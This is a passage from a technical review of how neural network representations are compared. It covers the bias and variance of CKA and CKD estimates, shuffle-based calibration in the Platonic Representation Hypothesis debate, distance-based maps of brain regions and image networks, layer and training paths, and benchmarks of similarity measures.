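If we record N neurons from the second network, the number of color neurons among them is our only information about p. The probability of each count is a polynomial in p. The average value of any estimator is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial in p. But the formulas for CKA and P² contain square roots and are not polynomials in p, so no estimator of either score can average to the true value over a whole range of p.

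The formula for CKD² is a polynomial, and two neurons are enough to estimate it without bias. The estimate is 2 if both are size neurons and 0 otherwise. Both are size neurons with probability (1 − p)², so the average estimate is 2(1 − p)². A single estimate is very inaccurate, but averaging over many pairs of neurons improves accuracy. For P and CKA, a better estimator can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

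### Why it helps to balance inputs and neurons

Xiong and colleagues also limit how much their estimate of CKD² varies between samples. Up to a constant, the variance is at most

CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

The first term shrinks as the two representations become more alike, so the estimate is more precise for similar networks. If the representations are identical, only ε² remains.

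Extra inputs can't make up for a shortage of neurons. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons in each network, the formula gives an ε of 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 reduces ε only to 0.02, while doubling both the inputs and the neurons reduces it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal when both are equally easy to increase. Neurons can be much harder to add, since showing a monkey another photograph takes a moment, while recording more neurons may require more electrodes.

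The two analyses have different targets, which explains why this result seems to contradict Pospisil and colleagues' finding that more neurons require more inputs. Pospisil and colleagues treat the N neurons as the whole system, so adding a neuron makes the system larger and the rotation easier to overfit. Xiong and colleagues treat the neurons as a sample from a fixed population, so each added neuron provides more data about that population. CKD also requires no alignment, so it has no rotation to overfit.

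The bound doesn't include the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that CKD avoids the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in data requirements as dimensions are added. However, the bound limits the absolute error, and the distances can shrink. If two unrelated populations each spread a variance of 1 per neuron evenly over R directions, their CKD² is 2/R. The same absolute error is then a much larger fraction of the distance when R is 1,000 than when it is 10.

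If noise is independent between neurons, showing each input once is enough for an unbiased estimate. If the noise is correlated between neurons, as it often is in the brain, two showings are necessary and sufficient. An experimenter with limited time can therefore use most of it for new inputs.

Xiong and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with random weights, on small image networks trained for two passes through ImageNet, and on the same monkey recordings that Chun and colleagues used. The variance followed the predicted pattern for different image sets and brain regions, while the variance of CKA in the same tests showed no consistent pattern.

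### Comparing many systems at once

As with the energy distance, random errors can make an estimate of CKD² negative or lead to violations of the triangle inequality. Xiong and colleagues correct all the distances together. They put the estimated inner products between every pair of kernels into a matrix, which should be positive semidefinite, and set any negative eigenvalues to zero. The corrected matrix is never further from the true matrix than the original estimate was, though its entries are no longer exactly unbiased.

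The same calculation gives each system a point in a flat space, and the distances between the points exactly equal the repaired distances. Standard methods for clustering, regression or classification can then use the points. Procrustes distances and the angles derived from CKA don't generally allow this.

In a comparison of four artificial networks and six monkey recordings, samples balanced between inputs and neurons ranked the pairs of systems about as accurately as samples with ten times as many of one but few of the other, and sometimes more accurately. CKD rankings from small samples were also closer to the full-data rankings than CKA rankings were, partly because CKA requires estimating a denominator as well as a numerator. But the two scores also have different true rankings, and CKD's depends partly on response strength. Electrode voltages and network activations have unrelated units,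 so CKD between a brain and a model means little until the researcher puts their responses on a common scale.

Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because it is mathematically tractable, and do not claim that it is generally better than other measures. They list its dependence on scale as a possible drawback and recommend using several measures together.

### Calibrating scores against chance

Shuffling can correct any score for chance similarity. Randomly reordering the rows of Y pairs X's responses with Y's responses to the wrong inputs, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. Repeating this many times shows what scores unrelated networks of the same size would get.

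Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used this method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to reexamine a prominent claim. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. Their evidence came from giving photographs to vision models and the captions to language models, then comparing the two sets of representations.

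Gröger and colleagues identify two ways chance could produce this trend. More capable models tend to have wider layers, and width raises the chance level of CKA and Procrustes similarity when the number of inputs stays fixed. More capable models also tend to have more layers. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons.

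The correction therefore has to cover the whole procedure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same order for every layer, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

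Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. The widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were images. For random activations of that width in both networks, the formula above gives an uncorrected CKA of 0.89. The researchers measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability:

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
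|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last score measures how much each input's ten nearest inputs in one network overlap with its ten nearest in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%, regardless of layer width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but find little evidence that they converge on the distances between inputs.

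Later papers agree that the nearest-neighbor trend survives calibration but dispute what it means. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the convergence isn't only local. For each network, they build a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then count the links that two trees share. This score also rises with the networks' ability after calibration, but the trend flattens as they require the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the tree score mostly repeats the local result.

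Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend disappears. When the maximum is taken over layers, the layer with the highest chance score may not be the one with the highest real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. The question of whether models converge on overall geometry is therefore still open.

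The nearest-neighbor score also depends on sample size. Koepke and colleagues found that it falls sharply when the number of inputs grows but the number of neighbors stays at ten. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the ten nearest inputs being closer together in a larger set, which means the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the score stayed nearly stable.

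According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But the similarity between vision and language models remains well below that between two models of the same kind.

Shuffling can't correct every sampling error. It shows what score unrelated networks would get, but not how much a small sample of neurons lowers the score of related ones. In the example of two identical populations with a CKA of 0.34, the input correction has already brought the chance level close to zero, so calibrating by shuffling would still leave the score far below 1.

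## What have these distances shown about neural networks?

When comparing a few pairs of networks, it is usually enough to rank them by similarity. But some researchers have placed dozens or thousands of representations in one space, where they look for clusters, fit regressions, and measure the lengths and angles of paths. Most of this work is on image classifiers and recordings from animal brains. A few of the findings depend on having a metric, but many would probably hold with any reasonable score.

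### From a table of distances to coordinates

The standard workflow comes from Williams and colleagues and has three stages:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of networks.
2. Give each network a list of coordinates, so that the Euclidean distances between the lists match the computed distances as closely as possible. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) does this by repeatedly moving the points to reduce the mismatch.
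3. Analyze the coordinates with standard methods, such as clustering, regression or PCA.

The second stage is there because most statistical methods work on coordinates rather than tables of distances. The coordinates usually can't reproduce the distances exactly. Take networks A, B and C again, and add a network W whose only neuron, (u + v)/√2, responds to a mixture of color and size. By the Riemannian shape distance, B and W are both exactly halfway between A and C, at 45° from each. In a flat space only one point is halfway between two others, so B and W would have to coincide, but they are 45° apart. The best flat map of these four networks gets every distance wrong by about 6%.

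Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to map real data well. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for 48 mouse brain regions, and by at most about 10% for 2,000 image-classification networks. Two dimensions were far too few, so to draw a picture they embedded the brain regions in 20 dimensions and plotted the two directions of greatest variance. Points that look far apart in such a picture are far apart, but points that look close may be far apart in a dimension that isn't plotted.

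MDS accepts any table of dissimilarities, so the workflow doesn't require a metric, but violations of the triangle inequality limit how accurate the map can be. The angles between A, B and C fit exactly on a line, but even the best map based on 1 − CKA gets every distance wrong by about 31%. CKA can also be mapped without approximation, because √(2 − 2 CKA) is the Euclidean distance between two kernel matrices after each is divided by its Frobenius norm, so the rescaled matrices can serve as the coordinates.

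### Brain regions and 2,000 image networks

The brain recordings came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public database. For each region, Williams and colleagues pooled the neurons from all recording sessions, averaged their responses to 1,600 movie frames over ten showings, and kept 100 principal components. On the resulting map, regions of the cortex separated from regions below it, and different layers of the same cortical area clustered together. A region's coordinates also predicted its anatomical hierarchy score, which describes its place in the brain's chain of processing. Because the map used only responses to the movie, these results link a region's function to its anatomy.

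The evidence for this link is modest. Williams and colleagues fit the regression to 29 regions, after excluding two with extreme scores, and they don't describe a test on held-out regions. A flexible regression with 20 coordinates can fit 29 scores closely even if the true relation is weak. They also smoothed the responses over dozens of neighboring frames, so the 1,600 frames contain roughly as much information as a few dozen independent inputs. With 100 components per region, the alignment can easily overfit, which makes the distances too small. The order of the distances may still be right, and the sensible grouping of regions suggests that much of it is.

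The tests on artificial networks were stronger. Williams and colleagues mapped the 2,000 NAS-Bench-101 networks separately for each of five layers. Networks that were close together in one layer tended to be close in the other four. The researchers then trained a regression to predict a network's classification accuracy from its coordinates on a map, using 80% of the networks for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The predictions were moderately good even from the first layer.

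This is surprising because the first layer has the same design in every network. Only the later layers differ, and they can influence the first layer only through the gradients they pass back during training. What the first layer learns therefore reflects the quality of the network's overall design.

These predictions may not need a metric. A regression can work with any coordinates that keep similar networks together, and Williams and colleagues didn't test whether coordinates based on CKA or RSA would predict accuracy less well. The advantage they demonstrate is that the map distorts the distances little, so researchers can treat its coordinates as a fair summary of them.

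### Layers as steps along a path

The same methods can compare the layers of a single network. Lange and colleagues treat the layers as points on a path from the input pixels to the correct labels. The pixels and the labels also form activation matrices with one row per image. The pixel matrix contains each image's pixel values, and the label matrix has one column per class, with a 1 where the image belongs to that class. Any of the distances can compare these matrices and the layers, because their rows correspond to the same images.

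A layer that only rotates or rescales its input takes a step of length zero. For any other layer, Lange and colleagues measure three things:

- **Step length** is the distance from one layer's representation to the next.
- **Interior angle** is the angle at a layer between the direction back to the previous layer and the direction on to the next. A straight path has angles of 180°.
- **Progress and deviation** are the parts of a step that point toward the labels and at right angles to that direction.

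They computed these for image classifiers from two families, VGG and ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. VGG stacks layers in a simple chain, and each block of layers in ResNet adds a correction to its input.

Their main results use angular CKA, the arccos of CKA, because they found it the easiest to interpret. It places every representation on a sphere, where shortest paths and angles have simple formulas. They also tested the Riemannian shape distance, using rotations without reflections and 100 principal components per layer. The affine-invariant distance was a poor fit for this problem because images of the same class have identical rows in the label matrix, which makes the kernel matrix singular and puts the labels infinitely far from every layer.

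Trained networks approached the labels step by step, but indirectly. For every 0.1 radians of progress, a block typically deviated by about 0.3 radians, so it moved at roughly 72° to the direction of the labels. This ratio was similar in both families. Deeper networks divided the path into smaller steps, and wider ResNets deviated less than narrower ones of the same depth.

Consecutive steps were also nearly perpendicular. The interior angles started slightly above 90° and moved closer to 90° during training, although Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the path, since every layer learns from the same error signal. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but this doesn't explain why the angles decreased. Lange and colleagues suggest three reasons for the indirect route: the chosen distances may not reflect how hard a transformation is to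 compute, the networks may be inefficient, or a single layer may be unable to move straight toward the labels. The last must be partly true, because the space of representations has more dimensions than a layer has parameters.

A later version of the work, *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), compares paths across tasks. Lange and colleagues showed the same CIFAR-10 images to every network. Networks of different designs that had been trained on CIFAR-10 followed nearly the same path. Networks trained on TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, began along a similar path and then branched off. This fits the idea that different image tasks share their early processing.

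The later version also changes how angular CKA is estimated. The plug-in estimate has a bias proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of images, and this is too large with the study's 1,000 images. The standard unbiased correction can't be written as an inner product between two vectors, so it doesn't give an angle on a sphere. Lange and colleagues instead use only the entries above the diagonal of each centered kernel matrix, which is symmetric. This reduces the bias to the order of 1/M², and the estimate is still an angle between two vectors.

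The findings about steps and angles need a metric whose distances are path lengths. With 1 − CKA, dividing a step into ten equal smaller ones would reduce its total length to about a tenth. The branching of the two tasks doesn't need a metric, because it requires only that networks trained on the same task be more similar in their later layers. Lange and colleagues note that ordinary CKA had already shown that wide and deep ResNets develop similar representations.

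### Networks trained on altered images

*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, by Tianxiao He, Alex Williams and Sarah Harvey, uses the Riemannian shape distance to study one training choice, data augmentation. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by rotating them, cropping them or adding noise. The usual explanation is that this teaches the network to respond in the same way to an image and its altered copies, but that doesn't tell us how its responses to unaltered images change. To find out, He, Williams and Harvey trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of augmentation, then showed them all the same 10,000 unaltered test images.

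The convolutional layers were too wide for the calculation, so any layer with more than 1,000 neurons was reduced to 1,000 principal components, which kept at least 75% of the variance. A representation that keeps exactly 75% lies 30° from the original, so the triangle inequality guarantees only that the reduction changes the distance between two networks by at most 60°. The actual error is probably much smaller, because similar networks should lose similar directions.

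**Is alignment necessary?** In the first experiment, all the networks had the same design (ResNet-18) and random seed, and differed only in the strength of the augmentation. The choice of alignment still made a large difference, although we might expect each neuron to play the same role in all the networks, which would let us compare them neuron by neuron. With the best orthogonal alignment, networks with similar noise levels were close together, and the series formed a smooth curve. With Patch-Gaussian augmentation, which has two settings (patch width and noise strength), the networks formed an ordered surface. Without alignment, the order disappeared in both cases.

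The order was regular enough to allow predictions. He, Williams and Harvey aligned each network to the one trained without augmentation and fitted a linear regression to the aligned responses. The regression accurately predicted the noise level or patch width used to train a held-out network, given only that network's responses to clean images. The ordered structure also appeared with other augmentations, and in a network they fine-tuned on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

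This experiment shows that a comparison should ignore rotations, but not that it needs a metric. The angle between unaligned matrices also obeys the triangle inequality, but it didn't recover the order. CKA also ignores rotations, so it might have recovered the order, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

**How large is the effect?** A distance of 20° between two networks means little without something to compare it with. He, Williams and Harvey compare the effect of augmentation with the effect of a new random seed. For two seeds i and j, let X₀ be the representation without augmentation and X_p the one with augmentation of strength p. The two average distances are

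D_aug = ½[θ*(X₀ⁱ, X_pⁱ) + θ*(X₀ʲ, X_pʲ)]

D_seed = ½[θ*(X₀ⁱ, X₀ʲ) + θ*(X_pⁱ, X_pʲ)]

The first changes the augmentation and keeps the seed, while the second changes the seed and keeps the augmentation. With noisy patches, the two averages were similar up to a noise strength of about 0.2, above which changing the augmentation had the larger effect. This held for both ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, with results averaged over three pairs of seeds.

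So a weak augmentation moves a network about as far as a new seed does, even when the initial weights stay the same. Very small changes early in training can lead a network to a different solution, which would explain this. The comparison mostly depends on which of two distances is larger, so the separation should appear at a similar noise strength under most rotation-invariant scores.

**Do different augmentations have different effects?** A third experiment used eight kinds of augmentation at four strengths each. Each kind produces a path that starts at the unaugmented network, and the angle between two paths shows whether they lead in similar directions. To find the direction from X to Y, we center both matrices, scale them to norm 1, align Y to X, and subtract cos θ* times X from the aligned Y. For example, giving network A a separate size neuron produces B, while mixing size into its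 color neuron produces W. B and W are both 45° from A, but in perpendicular directions.

The average angles between the eight paths ranged from about 60° to 81°. By He, Williams and Harvey's formula, shape space has about 9.5 million dimensions for 1,000 components and 10,000 images. They point out that two random directions in a space this large would almost always be very close to 90° apart, so they suggest that the smaller angles could reflect a real similarity between augmentations. Augmentations of the same type, such as geometric changes or added noise, did show some clustering.

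However, random directions may be the wrong baseline, because all the paths start from the same network, which is itself the result of one random training run. Suppose that augmentation has no consistent effect and each run ends at a random point around a common center. In a space with so many dimensions, any three runs form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angle between two paths is about 60°. If the augmentations also push networks in unrelated directions, the angle rises toward 90° as these pushes grow. Angles between 60° and 81° are therefore possible even if no two augmentations have anything in common. The differences between the angles are better evidence than their average, since the shared starting point affects every pair of paths.

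**Can the angles predict anything useful?** Researchers often combine several classifiers into an ensemble by averaging their predicted probabilities, which works best when the classifiers make different mistakes. He, Williams and Harvey built an ensemble for each pair of augmentations and compared its accuracy with the average accuracy of its members. The gain was larger when the angle between the two paths was larger. This result requires a geometry that defines angles, so it could have come from angular CKA but not directly from 1 − CKA. They didn't compare the angle with simpler predictors, such as how often the two sets of classifiers disagree.

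After alignment, each row of the difference between two activation matrices shows how the response to one image has changed. He, Williams and Harvey examined a ResNet-18 trained with 3% of its images in grayscale. In an early layer, the images whose responses changed most shared visible features such as bright background colors and diagonal edges. In the layer before the output, they saw no obvious pattern. This analysis needs the matched responses that the Procrustes and Riemannian distances provide through alignment, which a score computed from kernel matrices alone doesn't give. It doesn't use the triangle inequality.

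The study covers only image classifiers and traditional kinds of augmentation.

### One network during training

A network also follows a path as it learns. Krishnagopal measures this path with the Bures distance between the neurons' covariance matrices, rather than kernel matrices, after dividing each covariance matrix by its trace. The neurons don't need to be aligned because they keep their identity throughout a training run.

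The main result concerns tortuosity, the path's length relative to the direct distance. In one set of tasks, the network received ten random numbers and had to report whether an even or odd number of the first k were positive. Every task had two possible answers, but a larger k required the network to combine more inputs. In another set, the network received three photographs side by side, each of an animal or a vehicle, and had to answer the same kind of question about the first k.

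| Inputs to combine (k) | Numbers, stopped at 75% accuracy | Numbers, after 300 updates | Photographs, near 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.88 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 3.15 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 4.18 | 5.14 | not tested |

The second and third columns correct for different problems. Networks with k = 1 reached 75% accuracy after about 2 updates, and those with k = 4 took about 175, so they had many more updates in which to change direction. Training all the networks for 300 updates removes that difference but leaves them at different levels of accuracy. Tortuosity rose with k either way. The results for photographs come from only five seeds. One had a tortuosity of 13.9 at k = 3, which raises the average considerably, but all five showed the same order.

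Tortuosity requires a metric for the same reason the layer paths do. With 1 − NBS, a straight path recorded at 181 evenly spaced moments would have a tortuosity of about 1/180 instead of 1. Even with a metric, tortuosity depends on how often one records the network. When Krishnagopal kept only every twentieth checkpoint in a related experiment, the average tortuosity for k = 4 fell from 2.05 to 1.71, but the order of the tasks stayed the same.

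The choice of metric mattered much less. Krishnagopal repeated the measurements with the Frobenius distance and with √(1 − CKA), which are both metrics here, and the averages had the same order, so the finding isn't specific to Bures geometry. All four tasks were in the expected order for all ten seeds with the Bures distance, nine with the CKA distance and eight with the Frobenius distance.

Krishnagopal also reports that tortuosity predicts how stable a representation will be. Among networks that had learned the same task, those with less direct paths changed more during 30 further epochs of training and when Krishnagopal added small random changes to their weights. The direct distance from start to finish predicted neither kind of change. Part of the first association may result from the experiment's design, since a network that is still moving when the measurement ends has a longer path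 and will probably keep moving. This objection applies less to the second association.

Finally, Krishnagopal designed a training method that penalizes each update according to how far it moves the representation. At about 71% accuracy, the average tortuosity was 1.90, compared with 2.66 for Adam, a standard method. The new method took a more direct path but needed more updates, 66 instead of 47. These networks were tiny and could adjust their weights in only 24 directions, so the result shows that a training method can control the path, but not that controlling it helps.

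### Language models

Few studies have applied shape or Bures distances to large collections of language models. One obstacle is the width of the models' layers. In the earlier example of neurons that respond at random, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would appear to have a similarity of about 0.17 even with 100,000 probe inputs.

*The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) comes closest to the workflow of computing all pairwise distances, though it uses older, simpler models of text. It compares 90 topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of themes, and computes the Procrustes distance for all 4,005 pairs. It also scores each pair with Pearson's correlation. The two measures have a correlation of −0.99, so using a distance instead of an ordinary similarity score made almost no difference in this collection.

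Studies of language models use the Procrustes method to align representations more often than to measure the distance between them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) takes models each trained on a single language and looks for an orthogonal transformation that maps one model's sentence representations onto another's. A sentence's nearest neighbor was its translation in 0.2% of cases without the transformation and 88.7% with it.

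More flexible mappings fitted the representations more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.44 for the best linear mapping with an added constant, compared with 0.69 for the orthogonal one. Yet the orthogonal mapping found more of the correct translations. The paper attributes this to the orthogonal mapping preserving all the angles between sentences, while a flexible mapping can stretch some directions to reduce the error. The models therefore arrange sentences in similar ways, but an error of 0.69 is far from zero, so their representations don't have the same shape. This finding depends on restricting the alignment to orthogonal transformations, but not on the triangle inequality.

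*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, the relation that shape distances measure. But it compares language models from different families using a bias-corrected CKA, and then using the overlap between each word's ten nearest neighbors. Both scores gave the same ordering, so here too the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

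Some studies use versions of these distances that aren't metrics, such as the squared Procrustes distance. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares five language models with human ratings by reducing each pattern to two dimensions, aligning it to a shared template, and adding up the squared differences. Each pattern has only ten points, so the alignment and the reduction to two dimensions may both strongly affect the result.

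*Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) is more closely related to the Bures distance, which equals the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with mean zero. It considers how to find the small language model whose representations best match those of the large model it was trained to imitate. One version compares the two models' sets of sentence representations without pairing the sentences. This is useful if the models have processed different texts, but it doesn't measure whether they represent the same sentence similarly.

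CKA and nearest-neighbor scores are common in this field. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) compares language models layer by layer with CKA and a score based on topology. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) uses nearest-neighbor overlap to compare language models with models of images and other sensory data. The study in which Gröger and colleagues calibrated similarity scores against chance may be the largest application of a Procrustes score to language models.

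One minus the nearest-neighbor overlap is almost a metric. Suppose that for some input, networks X and Y disagree on two of the ten nearest neighbors, and Y and Z disagree on three. Any neighbor in X's list that is missing from Z's is either missing from Y's list or one of the three that Y and Z disagree on, so X and Z can disagree on at most five. One minus the overlap therefore obeys the triangle inequality, and so does its average over all inputs. The average is not quite a metric because it is zero whenever two networks give every input the same ten neighbors, even if the distances to those neighbors are completely different.

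Transformers also allow a simpler way to study paths through layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that keeps the same coordinates from one layer to the next, so we can subtract one layer's activations from another's without aligning them. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses this to follow individual prompts through a network, measuring Euclidean lengths and turning angles. These lengths obey the triangle inequality, but they describe how one prompt's activations move. The paths of Lange and colleagues describe how the arrangement of all the inputs changes. A layer that rotated every prompt's activations in the same way could add a lot of length to each prompt's path, but it would add none to the paths of Lange and colleagues.

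## Do these distances detect the differences that matter?

The metric axioms constrain how distances relate to one another, but they don't determine whether a large distance corresponds to a difference researchers care about, such as a difference in accuracy or in the features two networks use. Only experiments can settle that, and they need independent evidence of which networks differ in those ways.

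### Do the scores track changes in function?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took two criteria from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. They compared the Procrustes distance, CKA and projection-weighted CCA, mostly on BERT, an early language model.

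The specificity test compared BERT models trained from different random seeds. These models make similar predictions, so their corresponding layers should be close. However, projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, and the Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

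One sensitivity test removed the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between copies of the network trained from different random seeds. The test also measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any were removed, and guessing would give 50%.

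| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it squares the variances. For a layer with one direction of variance 100 and 1,000 directions of variance 1, deleting all the weak directions reduces NBS to 0.30 but CKA only to 0.95.

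Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark. In each collection of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and how much lower its accuracy was, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. Some tests used the accuracy of a linear classifier, and others used the whole model's accuracy on unusual inputs.

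| What varied, and the accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; two linear classifiers (average) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Seed and deleted components; linear classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
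| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier; corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The main argument for the Procrustes distance here is that it was never the worst of the three measures on language. Its average was only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. No measure did well in the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues present as a challenge for future measures.

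The third row complicates the specificity test. Its 100 models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy on the tricky sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. A measure that ignored the seed completely would miss this difference, so some sensitivity to the seed is useful.

None of this evidence shows that satisfying the triangle inequality is useful. Ding and colleagues used the squared Procrustes distance between rescaled matrices, which is not a metric. A rank correlation is the same for a distance and its square, so their results apply equally to θ*, but they support the way θ* compares networks rather than the fact that it is a metric.

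### Moving the score without changing the function

A measure can also fail by changing when the function does not. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) altered representations in ways that changed CKA but left the network's behavior almost intact. Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that Davari and colleagues could even choose the CKA scores between several layers in advance and then modify the layers to produce them. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), one weakness they exploited is that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs as a group.

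Network B, with its color and size neurons, shows how this can happen. Suppose we add a third neuron with the response k(1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which moves two of the four pictures one way and the other two the opposite way. If the next layer gives this neuron a weight of zero, the network's output stays exactly the same. The similarity between the original and the altered network is then:

| Strength k of the added neuron | CKA | NBS |
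|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The same manipulation therefore works on the shape distances, although a strong added neuron affects them less. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also lower CKA to about √(n/M) or less, where n is the number of dimensions in the original and M is the number of inputs. With ten equally strong dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA is 0.1. NBS also falls to 0.1, so a shape distance is no more robust to this noise than CKA.

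Whether these changes count as failures depends on what we want to compare. The third neuron carries information that a new readout could use, so a comparison of everything the layer represents should register it, but a comparison of what the network does with the layer should not.

Model stitching tests function more directly. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained layer between them, and checks how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on two sets of photographs. One version used altered test images that the first network represents in the same way as the originals. CKA on these images could differ considerably from the functional similarity measured by stitching.

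### A benchmark with 24 measures

The broadest comparison so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. In two of its six tests, networks should be further apart if their predictions differ more, either in accuracy or on individual inputs. Three others group networks by how they were trained, for example on correct or random labels. Networks in the same group should be closer to each other than to networks in other groups. In the last test, layers that are further apart in a network should have less similar representations.

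No measure won overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was the rarely used Jaccard similarity, a score of nearest-neighbor overlap. The Procrustes distance between rescaled matrices was consistently in the top half. A few results from the paper's detailed examples show how much the order changes:

| Test | θ* | P | CKA | Jaccard |
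|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in output, graphs | 0.63 | −0.18 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Differences in output, language | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Random or correct labels, language | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Random or correct labels, images | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength of augmentation, images | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers, images | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

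The rows for output and layer order are rank correlations. The others measure how well a score separates the groups, and 1 is perfect.

P and θ* often give very different results, although they differ mainly in whether they ignore the overall scale of the activations. Including scale helps identify language models trained on random labels, but on graphs it obscures how the distances relate to the networks' outputs. Choosing between P and θ* can therefore matter as much as choosing between a shape distance and CKA.

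The benchmark also includes θ* and the Procrustes distance between rescaled matrices. Their results are identical in every column of the detailed examples because each is an increasing function of the other and these tests depend only on the order of the scores. Being a metric therefore can't in itself improve a measure's results in a benchmark of this kind.

Some of the expected answers are questionable. Networks that memorize random labels might each do so differently, in which case a good measure should not score them as similar. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behavior may work differently inside. They also tested only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order. The tests based on accuracy have little statistical power because each uses only ten networks. In the detailed examples,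 neither P nor θ* had a statistically significant correlation with differences in accuracy.

### Separating families of models

Another test of a measure is whether it groups networks of the same kind. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 image networks from six families, defined by their design and by whether they had learned from labeled images. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* expands this study with the same four authors and 35 networks, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

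The main score, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. It divides the gap between the average similarity within a family and the average similarity between families by the typical spread of the similarities:

d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √(½(variance within + variance between))

If pairs from the same family average a similarity of 0.8 and pairs from different families average 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3. The first version of the study also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair from the same family is more similar than a random pair from different families.

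| Measure | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.814 |

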